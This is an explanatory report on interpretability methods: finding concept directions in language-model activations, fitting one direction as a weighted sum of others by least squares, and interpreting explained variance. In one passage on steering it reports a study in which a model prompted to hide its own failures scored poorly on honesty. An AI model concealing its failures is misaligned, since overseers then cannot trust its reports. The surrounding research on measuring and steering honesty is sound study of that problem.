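# Approximating a concept direction as a linear combination of other directions in model activations

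## What is a concept direction, and why write one as a sum of others?

Concept directions are a tool of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of those lists. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of a passage, for whether a statement is true, and for refusing a request. Some concepts seem to be made up of simpler ones. On one psychological account, jealousy requires that someone else did better and that the field matters to the person who lost out. If jealousy and each of its ingredients have directions, researchers can check whether the jealousy direction is roughly a weighted sum of the others. They compute the closest such sum at each layer of the model, and often take a close fit as evidence that the model represents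 jealousy by combining its ingredients. The sum is easy to compute, but it is harder to tell what a close fit is evidence for.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens but keeps the list the same length, often more than a thousand numbers (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation can be treated as an arrow, just as a pair of numbers can be treated as an arrow in the plane, but it has far more coordinates.

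Each layer adds its output to the existing activations rather than overwriting them, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer this way. A layer's output stays in the total until a later layer cancels it. Layers pass information along by addition, which is part of why it is natural to look for sums of directions.

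Work with concept directions mostly uses three operations on arrows, which are the dot product, cosine similarity and projection. In an invented example, the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (4, 3). Their dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, giving 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, by Pythagoras. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 24/25 = 0.96, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing only by the length of the direction gives the projection, 24/5 = 4.8, which measures how far the activation reaches along the direction. Researchers use the projection to score how strongly a text expresses the concept.

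### Where a concept direction comes from

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Researchers collect texts that express the concept and texts that do not, record an activation for each, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(x_j^{-})$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, the plus sign marks the $N$ texts with the concept, and the minus sign marks the $M$ texts without it.

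Matched pairs of texts make this cleaner. In one pair from the jealousy study by Shou and Guan (2026), *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show in both texts, and the next performer sounds like a professional in one and fumbles in the other. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels whatever the pair shares (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). As an example with made-up numbers, if a singing pair has activations (5, 2) and (1, 2) and a baseball pair has (7, 4) and (3, 4), the difference within each pair is (4, 0), because the second coordinate tracks the topic and drops out. But the method captures any linear signal that separates the two sets (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026), so if the texts with the concept are also gloomier, the direction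 will include gloom as well.

The other method trains a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell the two sets apart. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a coefficient, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. This puts a flat boundary between the two sets of activations, and the coefficients form a vector perpendicular to that boundary. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews this approach and calls the vector a concept activation vector.

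The difference in means and a trained classifier can give different directions for the same concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared them in two models. For compassion, the two directions had average cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 across layers. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. An invented example with two coordinates shows how correlated noise can cause such a gap. If the concept shifts only the first coordinate, by one unit, and noise of equal size affects both coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the difference in means is (1, 0). The best classifier has coefficients proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the second coordinate removes noise from the first. The cosine between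 these two directions is 0.78. Writing the classifier's direction as a sum of concept directions would therefore partly decompose the noise.

Difference in means also seems to give more consistent directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from two halves of the same data. For English text in one model, agreement was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for classifier coefficients, though the choice of layer and classifier settings may have contributed to the gap. For Yoruba text in the same model, agreement was 0.105 and −0.016 respectively. Neither method found a stable direction there, so there would be little point in decomposing the results into other directions.

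### The linear representation hypothesis

All this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known early support came from word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a concept that fails the test isn't one of the features it covers. Even the word-vector result is fragile. One well-known set of vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.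 Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the hypothesis as an equation. An activation is a sum of concept vectors:

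$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

They also point out that a sum does not preserve order. If a network stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of the vectors for 2, 1, and 7, it could not distinguish that sequence from 2, 7, 1.

This equation describes activations and doesn't imply that complex concepts are sums of simple ones. Jealousy could be one of the $c$'s, perpendicular to all the others, and the hypothesis would still hold. Nor does a model have to build complex concepts from simple ones to save space, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of linearly stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Finding out whether the jealousy direction is made up of other concept directions takes experiments.

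### The question, and three claims inside it

Call the direction under study the target direction $t$, and the candidate ingredients the component directions $c_1, \dots, c_k$. The question is whether

$$t = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k + r$$

holds with a small $r$. The numbers $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the weights, and $r$ is the residual, the part of the target that the sum leaves over (no relation to the residual stream). The components may be directions that a researcher chose in advance, or may come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

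If a concept direction is a sum of others, that could explain some side effects of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. Braun cites a finding that steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests, which would make sense if the refusal direction contained some negative sentiment. A monitor could also show which component was behind a high score, and an engineer could turn down one component without changing the others. Shou and Guan hope to detect and suppress jealousy in this way. Steering with whole directions already has large effects. When Herbster and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own failures, it scored 24 out of 100 for honesty, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. Adding an honesty direction at layer 26 raised the score from 24 to 75.

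These hopes rest on different claims, though, and "jealousy is a combination of its ingredients" can mean any of them:

1. The span claim: the target lies near the span of the components, that is, near some weighted sum of them.
2. The computation claim: the model computes the target from the components, so that some layer reads the ingredients and writes jealousy.
3. The behaviour claim: the weighted sum, put in place of the target, has the same effect on what the model does.

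Least squares tests only the span claim, which can hold even when the computation claim is false. A model might detect jealousy directly from words like "envious" and store it close to anger because jealous and angry passages tend to continue in similar ways. Conversely, a layer could detect that both ingredients are present and write the result in a new direction perpendicular to both. The model would then compute jealousy from its ingredients, but the fit would explain none of the jealousy direction. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it, and stress that reading a concept off the activations cannot show whether the model uses it.

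Either the behaviour claim or the span claim can also hold without the other. In an invented example, the target is (10, 10, 1) and the components are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best sum is (10, 10, 0), which captures 200/201 of the target's squared length, or 99.5%. If the later layers respond only to the third coordinate, that sum has no effect on them. If the target is instead (1, 1, 2), the best sum is (1, 1, 0), which captures only a third of the squared length. It still has the same effect as the target if the later layers respond only to the first two coordinates.

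Zhang and McCoy measured both the fit and its effect on output, but for approximations of whole activations instead of concept directions. In small networks that copy or reverse number sequences, their approximations reached an average explained variance of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they substituted the approximations for the real activations, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. The unexplained 6% of the variance evidently mattered little to those networks' outputs, which could not have been determined from the fit alone.

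### Two precursors

The idea predates the current work on language models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, applied it to networks that label photographs. The last layer of such a network has a list of coefficients for each label, called the class weight vector. The score for "living room" is the dot product of that label's vector with the image's activation, plus a constant, so the class vector is a direction that can be decomposed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 660 objects and parts of objects, used the classifiers' coefficients as concept vectors, and wrote each class vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual. They added concepts one at a time, choosing the one that shrank the residual most, and allowed only positive weights because a negative amount of an object is hard to interpret.

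Taking the dot product of each term with the activation splits the score into one contribution per term. For one living-room picture, wall supplied 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3%, table 6.25% and the residual 40.2%. These are shares of one prediction's score, not explained variance. The split is exact because the last layer only takes dot products, so the residual's contribution is the part of the score that the named concepts miss. In the middle of a network, many nonlinear steps still follow, so the same method does not automatically give an exact split of the final score.

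The fit for one network's "crosswalk" prediction included the concept "airplane", which Zhou and colleagues read as a sign that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. It is also possible that the vocabulary lacked the right concept and the fit used the closest one available. For scene labels in one network, the mean residual was 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues took this to mean that most of the network's behaviour lay outside the 660 concepts in the vocabulary.

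Guo and Choi (2021), in *Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning*, applied this idea to emotions. They trained a network to sort short descriptions of situations into 32 emotions and averaged its internal vectors for each emotion. They treated eight of these emotions as basic, following the psychologist Robert Plutchik. For each of the other 24, they tried every pair of basic emotions, with weights between 0.1 and 0.9 that add up to 1, and kept the mixture with the highest cosine similarity to the target emotion's vector. If the weights moved in steps of 0.1, as the published values suggest, they compared 252 candidates per emotion (28 pairs times 9 weight settings).

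A search like this always returns a best mixture, even if it matches the target poorly. The table gives some of the mixtures that Guo and Choi report. The last column, calculated for this report, is the square of the cosine, which is the share of the target's squared length that the mixture captures when rescaled to the best length. This follows from a right triangle in which the target is the hypotenuse and its projection onto the mixture is the adjacent side.

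| Emotion | Best pair | Cosine | Cosine squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| furious | 0.9 angry + 0.1 trusting | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| excited | 0.5 anticipating + 0.5 joyful | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| lonely | 0.2 afraid + 0.8 sad | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| guilty | 0.1 trusting + 0.9 sad | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| jealous | 0.3 disgusted + 0.7 angry | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Guo and Choi's mixture for guilty, mostly sad with a little trust, captures half a per cent of the target, even though it sounds plausible as psychology. They left guilty, jealous and nostalgic out of their diagram because the cosines fell below 0.1, but written out, these mixtures look no different from the one for excited. A high cosine doesn't show that both emotions belong in the mixture either. Furious is very nearly angry, and its mixture includes trust at least partly because the search could not give either emotion in a pair a weight of zero. Twelve of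 the 24 mixtures are at that limit, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

The near-zero cosine for jealousy is weak evidence that jealousy has no parts. Training had pushed this network to keep its 32 emotions apart, which may well have separated vectors that are closer together in an ordinary language model. Disgust and anger may also be the wrong components. In the psychological account that Shou and Guan follow, jealousy consists of features of the situation (a rival's success and how much the field matters), and neither was among the eight.

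## How are the weights computed at each layer?

Least squares makes a search like Guo and Choi's unnecessary. It finds the best weights for any number of components at once, and it needs only the dot products between the directions. Researchers repeat the calculation at every layer:

1. Pick a layer $l$. Compute the target direction $t$ and the component directions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ from activations at that layer, using the same extraction method and token position for all of them.
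2. Divide each direction by its length, so that every direction has length 1.
3. Find the weights that make the residual $r = t - (w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_k c_k)$ as short as possible.
4. Record the weights, the explained variance R² and the residual.
5. Move to the next layer and start again.

### Making the directions comparable

Step 1 requires the most judgement. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) extracted two sets of directions for four values, such as social justice, that come up in questions about climate policy. One set came from classifiers trained to detect whether a question involves the value, and the other from differences in means between neutral prompts and prompts that give the model a persona with that value. The cosines between the two sets were only 0.01 to 0.09. If the target came from one set and the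 components from the other, even a direction for the same value would explain under 1% of the target, since 0.09² is about 0.008.

The algorithm is probably not the main reason, since Herbster and colleagues got fairly similar directions from the same two algorithms. Pan and colleagues changed the texts as well as the algorithm. One set of texts contrasts questions on different topics, and the other contrasts a persona prompt with a neutral one. Every part of the method has to match, including what the texts contrast.

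Token position also matters, though how much depends on the extraction method. Shou and Guan end each prompt with an unfinished answer, such as "The level of advantage is", and take the activation at the last token, just before the model completes the answer. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the directions of highest variance at different token positions were nearly perpendicular to one another, but directions fitted to personality scores were not.

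Anyone who cleans the target direction should clean the components the same way. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), for example, computes an average activation for each emotion and subtracts its projection onto a subspace derived from 40 neutral stories. If only the target is cleaned like this, the components keep a neutral part that the target lacks, and the fit gets worse just because the directions were processed differently.

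A direction from one layer may also be useless at another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers 17 concepts in 29 models and compares each concept's direction at the start and end of the band of layers where it forms. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.1 in 15.4% of the 493 concept-model pairs. The early estimates are noisier, which exaggerates the difference, but it is still safer to extract every direction again at each layer.

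### Solving for the weights

At the best weights, the residual is perpendicular to every component. If it had a positive dot product with one of them, adding slightly more of that component would shorten the residual, and if the dot product were negative, adding slightly less would. So for each component $c_i$,

$$c_i \cdot (t - w_1 c_1 - \dots - w_k c_k) = 0.$$

Moving the target to the other side gives one equation per component:

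$$(c_i \cdot c_1)\,w_1 + \dots + (c_i \cdot c_k)\,w_k = c_i \cdot t.$$

These are the normal equations. They look simpler with the dot products between components collected in a table $G$, the Gram matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $c_i \cdot c_j$. The dot products with the target go into a list $b$, with $b_i = c_i \cdot t$. Then

$$G w = b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = G^{-1} b.$$

The inverse of $G$ exists as long as no component is a weighted sum of the others. When all the directions have length 1, $G$ is the table of cosines between components and $b$ lists their cosines with the target. Anyone with these cosines can therefore redo the fit without access to the model.

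The normal equations also mean that the fitted sum has the same dot product with each component as the target does. Pan and colleagues use the same algebra to steer a model towards several values at once. They choose how far the combined push should move the activation along each value's direction, and $G^{-1}$ converts those amounts into multipliers. Without this correction, a push towards one value also moves the activation along every direction that overlaps with it. They measured how often judges saw more of the intended value in a response and subtracted the average for the other values. In a small Llama model, the correction raised this difference from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

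If the components are all perpendicular to one another, $G$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each weight is a dot product. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) assumes this in its theory. It writes the direction for a new persona as a weighted sum of directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) plus a perpendicular residual. The paper acknowledges that real trait directions can be correlated, in which case computing the weights requires the full Gram matrix.

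### The fit as a projection

All the weighted sums of two components form a plane through the origin, and with more components they form a higher-dimensional flat space. In both cases, this set is called the span. The fitted sum $p$ is the point in the span closest to the target, which is the target's projection onto the span. The target, $p$ and the residual form a right triangle with the target as the hypotenuse.

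For a target of length 1, the explained variance is one minus the squared length of the residual. By Pythagoras this equals the squared length of $p$. The residual is perpendicular to $p$, so $p \cdot p = p \cdot t$, and expanding $p$ into its components gives

$$R^2 = p \cdot t = w_1 (c_1 \cdot t) + \dots + w_k (c_k \cdot t) = b \cdot w.$$

The cosine of the angle between the target and its projection is the length of $p$ divided by the length of the target, which is 1. Squaring that cosine gives R² again. (For a target of any other length, $b \cdot w$ has to be divided by the target's squared length.)

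As a made-up example, let the target have cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with two components, whose cosine with each other is 0.3. The normal equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving them gives

$$w_1 = \frac{0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.45}{0.91} \approx 0.49, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.91} \approx 0.35.$$

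The explained variance, R², is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.47, and the residual has length √(1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.73. Both weights are smaller than the corresponding cosines because the components overlap. Using the cosines as weights would lower R² to 0.43. Summing the squared cosines would give 0.61, which is too high because it counts the overlap twice.

Replacing the components with perpendicular axes for the same span gives the same answer. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, use this method to steer several traits separately. They project an activation onto the span, convert the result into one coordinate per trait, change the chosen coordinates, and add the unchanged residual back. In the example, the first axis is $c_1$. The second is what remains of $c_2$ after subtracting 0.3 $c_1$, scaled to length 1. The target's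 coordinates on these axes are 0.6 and about 0.335. Because the axes are perpendicular, the squares of these coordinates can be added to give 0.36 + 0.11 ≈ 0.47.

An R² of 0.47 means that the target is about 47 degrees from the span of the other directions, because the cosine of that angle is the square root of R², or 0.69. Since the angle is more than 45 degrees, the target is slightly closer to being perpendicular to the span than to lying in it.

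Some researchers report the same geometry on another scale. Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, use one minus the relative length of the residual, without squaring, and call it the explained fraction. Without a penalty on the weights, the relative length is the sine of the angle. The two scales give quite different numbers for the same fit:

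| R² | Angle to the span | Residual length | One minus residual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60° | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.47 | 47° | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 30° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 18° | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 6° | 0.10 | 0.90 |

### Normalising and purifying

Dividing the directions by their lengths does not change R² in an ordinary fit, because if a component doubles in length, its weight halves and the fitted sum stays the same. Normalising makes the weights easier to compare, since raw lengths can differ greatly. In their steering experiments, Shou and Guan multiplied unit-length directions by 15 in Llama and Qwen models but by 3,000 in Gemma models, whose activations are much larger.

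Normalising the activations before averaging them changes the direction of the average. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) points almost entirely along the first coordinate. If both activations are first scaled to length 1, they contribute equally, and the average points halfway between the axes. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) rescale every activation this way before looking for important directions, so that a few long activations do not dominate.

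Shou and Guan also purify their components, subtracting from each one its projection onto the others and rescaling the result. The purified components are still weighted sums of the original ones, so the span and R² do not change, but the weights do. In the worked example, the weights go from 0.49 and 0.35 to 0.63 and 0.52, while R² stays at 0.47. Weights for purified components therefore can't be compared directly with weights for unpurified ones.

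### Ridge penalties

When components overlap heavily, small errors in the directions can cause large changes in the weights. Pan and colleagues gauge this risk with the condition number of $G$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For two unit-length components with positive cosine $\rho$, the condition number is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 1.9 in the worked example. Ogasawara and colleagues' directions for "coordination" and "power" have a correlation of 0.87, which would give a condition number of about 14. In one Llama model, Pan and colleagues' steering directions had condition numbers from 11.3 to 16.4, compared with 1.75 for their classifier directions.

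Ridge regression steadies the weights by penalising large ones. It minimises the squared length of the residual plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, and the solution becomes

$$w = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} b,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here normalising does matter, because a short component needs a larger weight and so pays a larger penalty.

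With $\lambda = 1$, the weights in the worked example shrink to 0.27 and 0.21, and R² falls from 0.47 to 0.38. Almost all of that drop comes from the fitted sum being too short. Its direction hardly changes, so its squared cosine with the target is still 0.47. R² and the squared cosine are therefore no longer equal in a ridge fit, and the shortcut $b \cdot w$ gives 0.27, which matches neither. A study that uses ridge should report $\lambda$, and preferably the cosine as well.

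There is little reason to add a penalty with two or three well-separated components, but Desai and Narendra had much more reason to because they had hundreds. They wanted to predict whether edited images would help train an image classifier when real examples are scarce. Their target was the coefficient vector of a linear classifier trained on real images, and each component was the difference between an image's embedding (the list of numbers a vision model assigns to it) and the embedding of its edited version. For chest X-rays edited to show pneumonia, they had 1,036 components in spaces of 512 or 384 dimensions. Ordinary least squares left almost no residual, as it nearly always can when there are more components than dimensions.

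That near-perfect fit did not predict how well networks trained on the pneumonia images would perform. They did worst of the five datasets, with a best F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.64, compared with at least 0.88 for the others. Unlike the unpenalised fit, the ridge (penalised) fits identified the weak dataset, ranking pneumonia last in all three embedding spaces. This comparison covers only five datasets, and part of the residual in the ridge fits comes from shrinkage, so their explained fractions can't be converted into angles.

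Penalising the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares sets some weights to exactly zero, which is useful when the components come from a large dictionary.

### Non-negative weights

Requiring positive weights, as Zhou and colleagues did for photographs, can lower R² but never raise it. In the worked example it changes nothing, since both weights are already positive. It does lower R² if, for example, the components have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 with the target. Ordinary least squares then gives weights of 1.06 and −0.44 and an R² of 0.56. With non-negative weights, the second component gets a weight of zero and R² falls to 0.49.

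Requiring non-negative weights can worsen the fit much more. When Desai and Narendra did this for images of skin lesions in the embedding space of the vision model CLIP, the relative residual length rose from 0.268 to 0.558, so R² fell from 0.93 to 0.69. They suggest that subtracting some differences lets irrelevant variation cancel out.

The case for positive weights is weaker for concept directions than for objects in photographs, because the sign of a difference in means is often a matter of convention. Shou and Guan include a control direction that separates Tuesday from Thursday. Swapping the two days reverses the direction. A non-negative fit could then keep a component that it would otherwise have dropped, whereas ordinary least squares would only change the sign of the weight.

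### A different measure of size

So far, the length of the residual has counted every coordinate equally. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, weight errors by their estimated effect on the model's answer. They decompose task vectors, which record how an activation changes on average when the prompt includes instructions or examples for a task. One component raises all the candidate answers together, and the other raises the correct answer above its rivals. If $C$ is the matrix with the components as its columns and $M$ is the matrix that defines the weighting, the solution becomes

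$$w = (C^{\top} M C + \varepsilon I)^{-1} C^{\top} M t,$$

with a small ridge penalty $\varepsilon$. Setting $M$ to the identity matrix brings back the ordinary ridge fit.

This can change whether a fit is considered good. In the earlier example with the target (10, 10, 1), the fit was nearly perfect but missed the only coordinate that affected the later layers. The fit would be poor under a measure that reflected those layers' response. Horiba and colleagues' measure only approximates this, since it converts an activation straight into scores for the candidate answers and skips the layers in between. An R² computed with such a measure can't be compared with an ordinary R².

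### The intercept problem

Regression software often adds an intercept, a constant that the fit can include without penalty. When the data points are the coordinates of the target direction, the intercept adds the same constant to every coordinate. This is equivalent to including the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) as an extra component, even though it isn't one of the chosen concept directions.

Suppose the target is (1, 2, 3) and the component is (−4, −1, 2). Their dot product is −4 − 2 + 6 = 0, so without an intercept the component explains none of the target. With an intercept, one third of the component plus 7/3 in every coordinate gives exactly (1, 2, 3), and R² rises from 0 to 1.

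The result with an intercept also depends on the coordinate system. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate in both vectors gives (−1, 2, 3) and (4, −1, 2). All lengths and angles are unchanged, and the R² without an intercept is still 0. With an intercept, R² falls from 1 to 0.40 because the all-ones vector stays fixed while the other two change. The R² with an intercept therefore can't be a fact about how the two directions relate, since it changes when an axis is reversed.

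In practice, the intercept usually does little harm. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096 with the all-ones vector, so the intercept can explain very little of it. Treating the all-ones vector as special is also easier to justify in some transformers, such as GPT-2. They subtract the average of the coordinates before each layer processes the activation, which removes any component along that vector. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models do not do this.

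Switching the intercept off is not always enough, because the standard R² function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, compares the residual with the target's spread around its mean even when the fit has no intercept. For the target (1, 2, 3) and the component (−4, −1, 2), it returns −6 instead of 0. Computing R² directly as one minus the squared residual length divided by the squared target length avoids this.

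An intercept is harmless in a score fit, where each data point is a text or a token instead of a coordinate. The constant accounts for the average score and has the same meaning in any coordinate system. Lee and Vijayan gave models lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and projected the activations onto one axis at a time. They then used 1,000 examples to fit the answer word's score as a weighted sum of the scores of the question word and the separator before the answer, plus a constant. Shou and Guan's regression also has an intercept, but they first shift each score to have an average of zero, so least squares sets the intercept to zero.

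## What does the explained variance measure?

Papers use "explained variance" for both the R² of a vector fit and the R² of a score fit. For the same target and components, one can be close to 0 while the other is close to 1. Papers also use the term for the share of the activations' total variance that lies along a single direction, which involves no fit.

### From coordinates to scores

The data points in a vector fit are the coordinates of the target direction, while those in a score fit, such as Shou and Guan's for jealousy, are texts. In a score fit, R² is therefore the share of the variation in the target's scores across texts that the component scores predict.

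The two fits are closely related. Let $h$ be a text's activation minus the average activation over all the texts (an intercept has the same effect), and let $C$ be the matrix with the component directions as its columns. The target's score is $h \cdot t$ and the predicted score is $h \cdot (Cw)$, so the error for that text is

$$h \cdot t - h \cdot (Cw) = h \cdot (t - Cw) = h \cdot r.$$

Here $r$ is the residual, just as in a vector fit. Squaring the error and averaging over the texts gives

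$$\text{average of } (h \cdot r)^2 = r^{\top} \Sigma\, r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ of $h$. Both fits therefore choose the weights that minimise

$$(t - Cw)^{\top} M\, (t - Cw), \qquad\text{with}\qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{r^{\top} M\, r}{t^{\top} M\, t}.$$

For a vector fit, $M$ is the identity matrix. For a score fit, $M$ is $\Sigma$.

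It is easier to see what $\Sigma$ does on its own axes, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another in the linear sense. If the activations have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along these axes and the residual has coordinates $r_1, r_2, \dots$ on them, then

$$r^{\top} \Sigma\, r = \lambda_1 r_1^2 + \lambda_2 r_2^2 + \dots$$

A score fit weights the squared error on each axis by the variance of the texts' activations along that axis, while a vector fit weights all axes equally. An error on an axis where the texts hardly differ therefore barely lowers the score fit's R², but an equal error on a high-variance axis lowers it a lot. With a single component, the vector fit's R² is the squared cosine between the component and the target, and the score fit's R² is the squared correlation between their scores.

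If a score fit has no intercept and the average activation $\mu$ is not subtracted, then $M$ becomes $\Sigma + \mu\mu^{\top}$. Two directions that both overlap with $\mu$ can then give a high R², measured from zero rather than from the mean score, even if their scores are uncorrelated.

### How far the two can part

In an invented example, the target and a single component both have length 1. Both have a coordinate of 0.3 on one shared axis, and the rest of one is perpendicular to the rest of the other. Their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the vector fit has an R² of 0.09² = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

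Now suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the common axis and 1 along every other axis. The target's scores and the component's scores each have a variance of 0.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 1 = 9.91. Only the common axis contributes to their covariance, which is 0.09 × 100 = 9. The correlation is 9/9.91 ≈ 0.91, so the score fit has an R² of 82%.

The directions are nearly perpendicular, but their scores agree because most of the variation in both comes from the one axis they share. How well they agree depends on the texts:

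| Variance along the common axis | R² of the vector fit | R² of the score fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 98% |

A researcher could move down this table just by choosing texts that differ more along the common axis, without changing either direction.

The two fits also give the component different weights, 0.09 in the vector fit and 0.91 in the score fit. Approximating the target vector as 0.91 times the component would leave a residual longer than the target, with an R² of −66%.

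The vector fit can also explain more than the score fit. Suppose the target has a coordinate of 0.95 along the component and 0.32 along a perpendicular axis, and the activations have variance 100 along that axis and 1 elsewhere. The vector fit explains 90% of this target, but the score fit explains only 8%, because most of the variation in the target's scores comes from the perpendicular axis.

### The share of variance along one direction

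The third quantity needs no components. For a direction $u$ of length 1, it is

$$\frac{u^{\top} \Sigma\, u}{\text{total variance}},$$

where the total variance is the sum of the variances along all the axes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, calculated it for directions that separate true statements from false ones. They trained a linear classifier for each of nine tasks on activations from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also found the direction of highest variance among those perpendicular to each truth direction.

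| Task | Share along the truth direction | Share along the largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| One negated fact | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| Double counting over six cities | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% |
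| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% |

The shares range from about 0.5% to 29% within one layer of one model. Even the smallest is about 20 times the average share for a direction in this space, which is 1/4,096, or 0.024%.

A direction can separate true statements from false ones well even if it explains a small share of the variance. Poulis and colleagues measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For counting over two cities, the classifier's AUROC was about 1.0 with a share of 3.28%. The share also doesn't reliably show which tasks have better separation. Truth has a slightly larger share for counting over five cities than for one-step arithmetic, but when plotted, the arithmetic statements separated visibly and the counting statements hardly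 did. The one-step arithmetic classifier even separated true from false statements for the three kinds of factual statement in the first rows of the table, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

A direction can separate true statements from false ones while explaining little of the variance, as an invented example shows. Suppose equal numbers of true and false statements score about 1 and −1 along a direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The variance along the direction is 1.01, and the two groups don't overlap. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 100, this direction explains about 1% of the total. Doubling the variance in the other directions would roughly halve that share, but the groups would remain just as well separated along this one.

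The share of variance a direction explains also doesn't measure how much the model uses that direction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network classified new inputs perfectly by both features, using the same kind of linear readout for each. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. This gap was partly due to the order of learning, because it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first.

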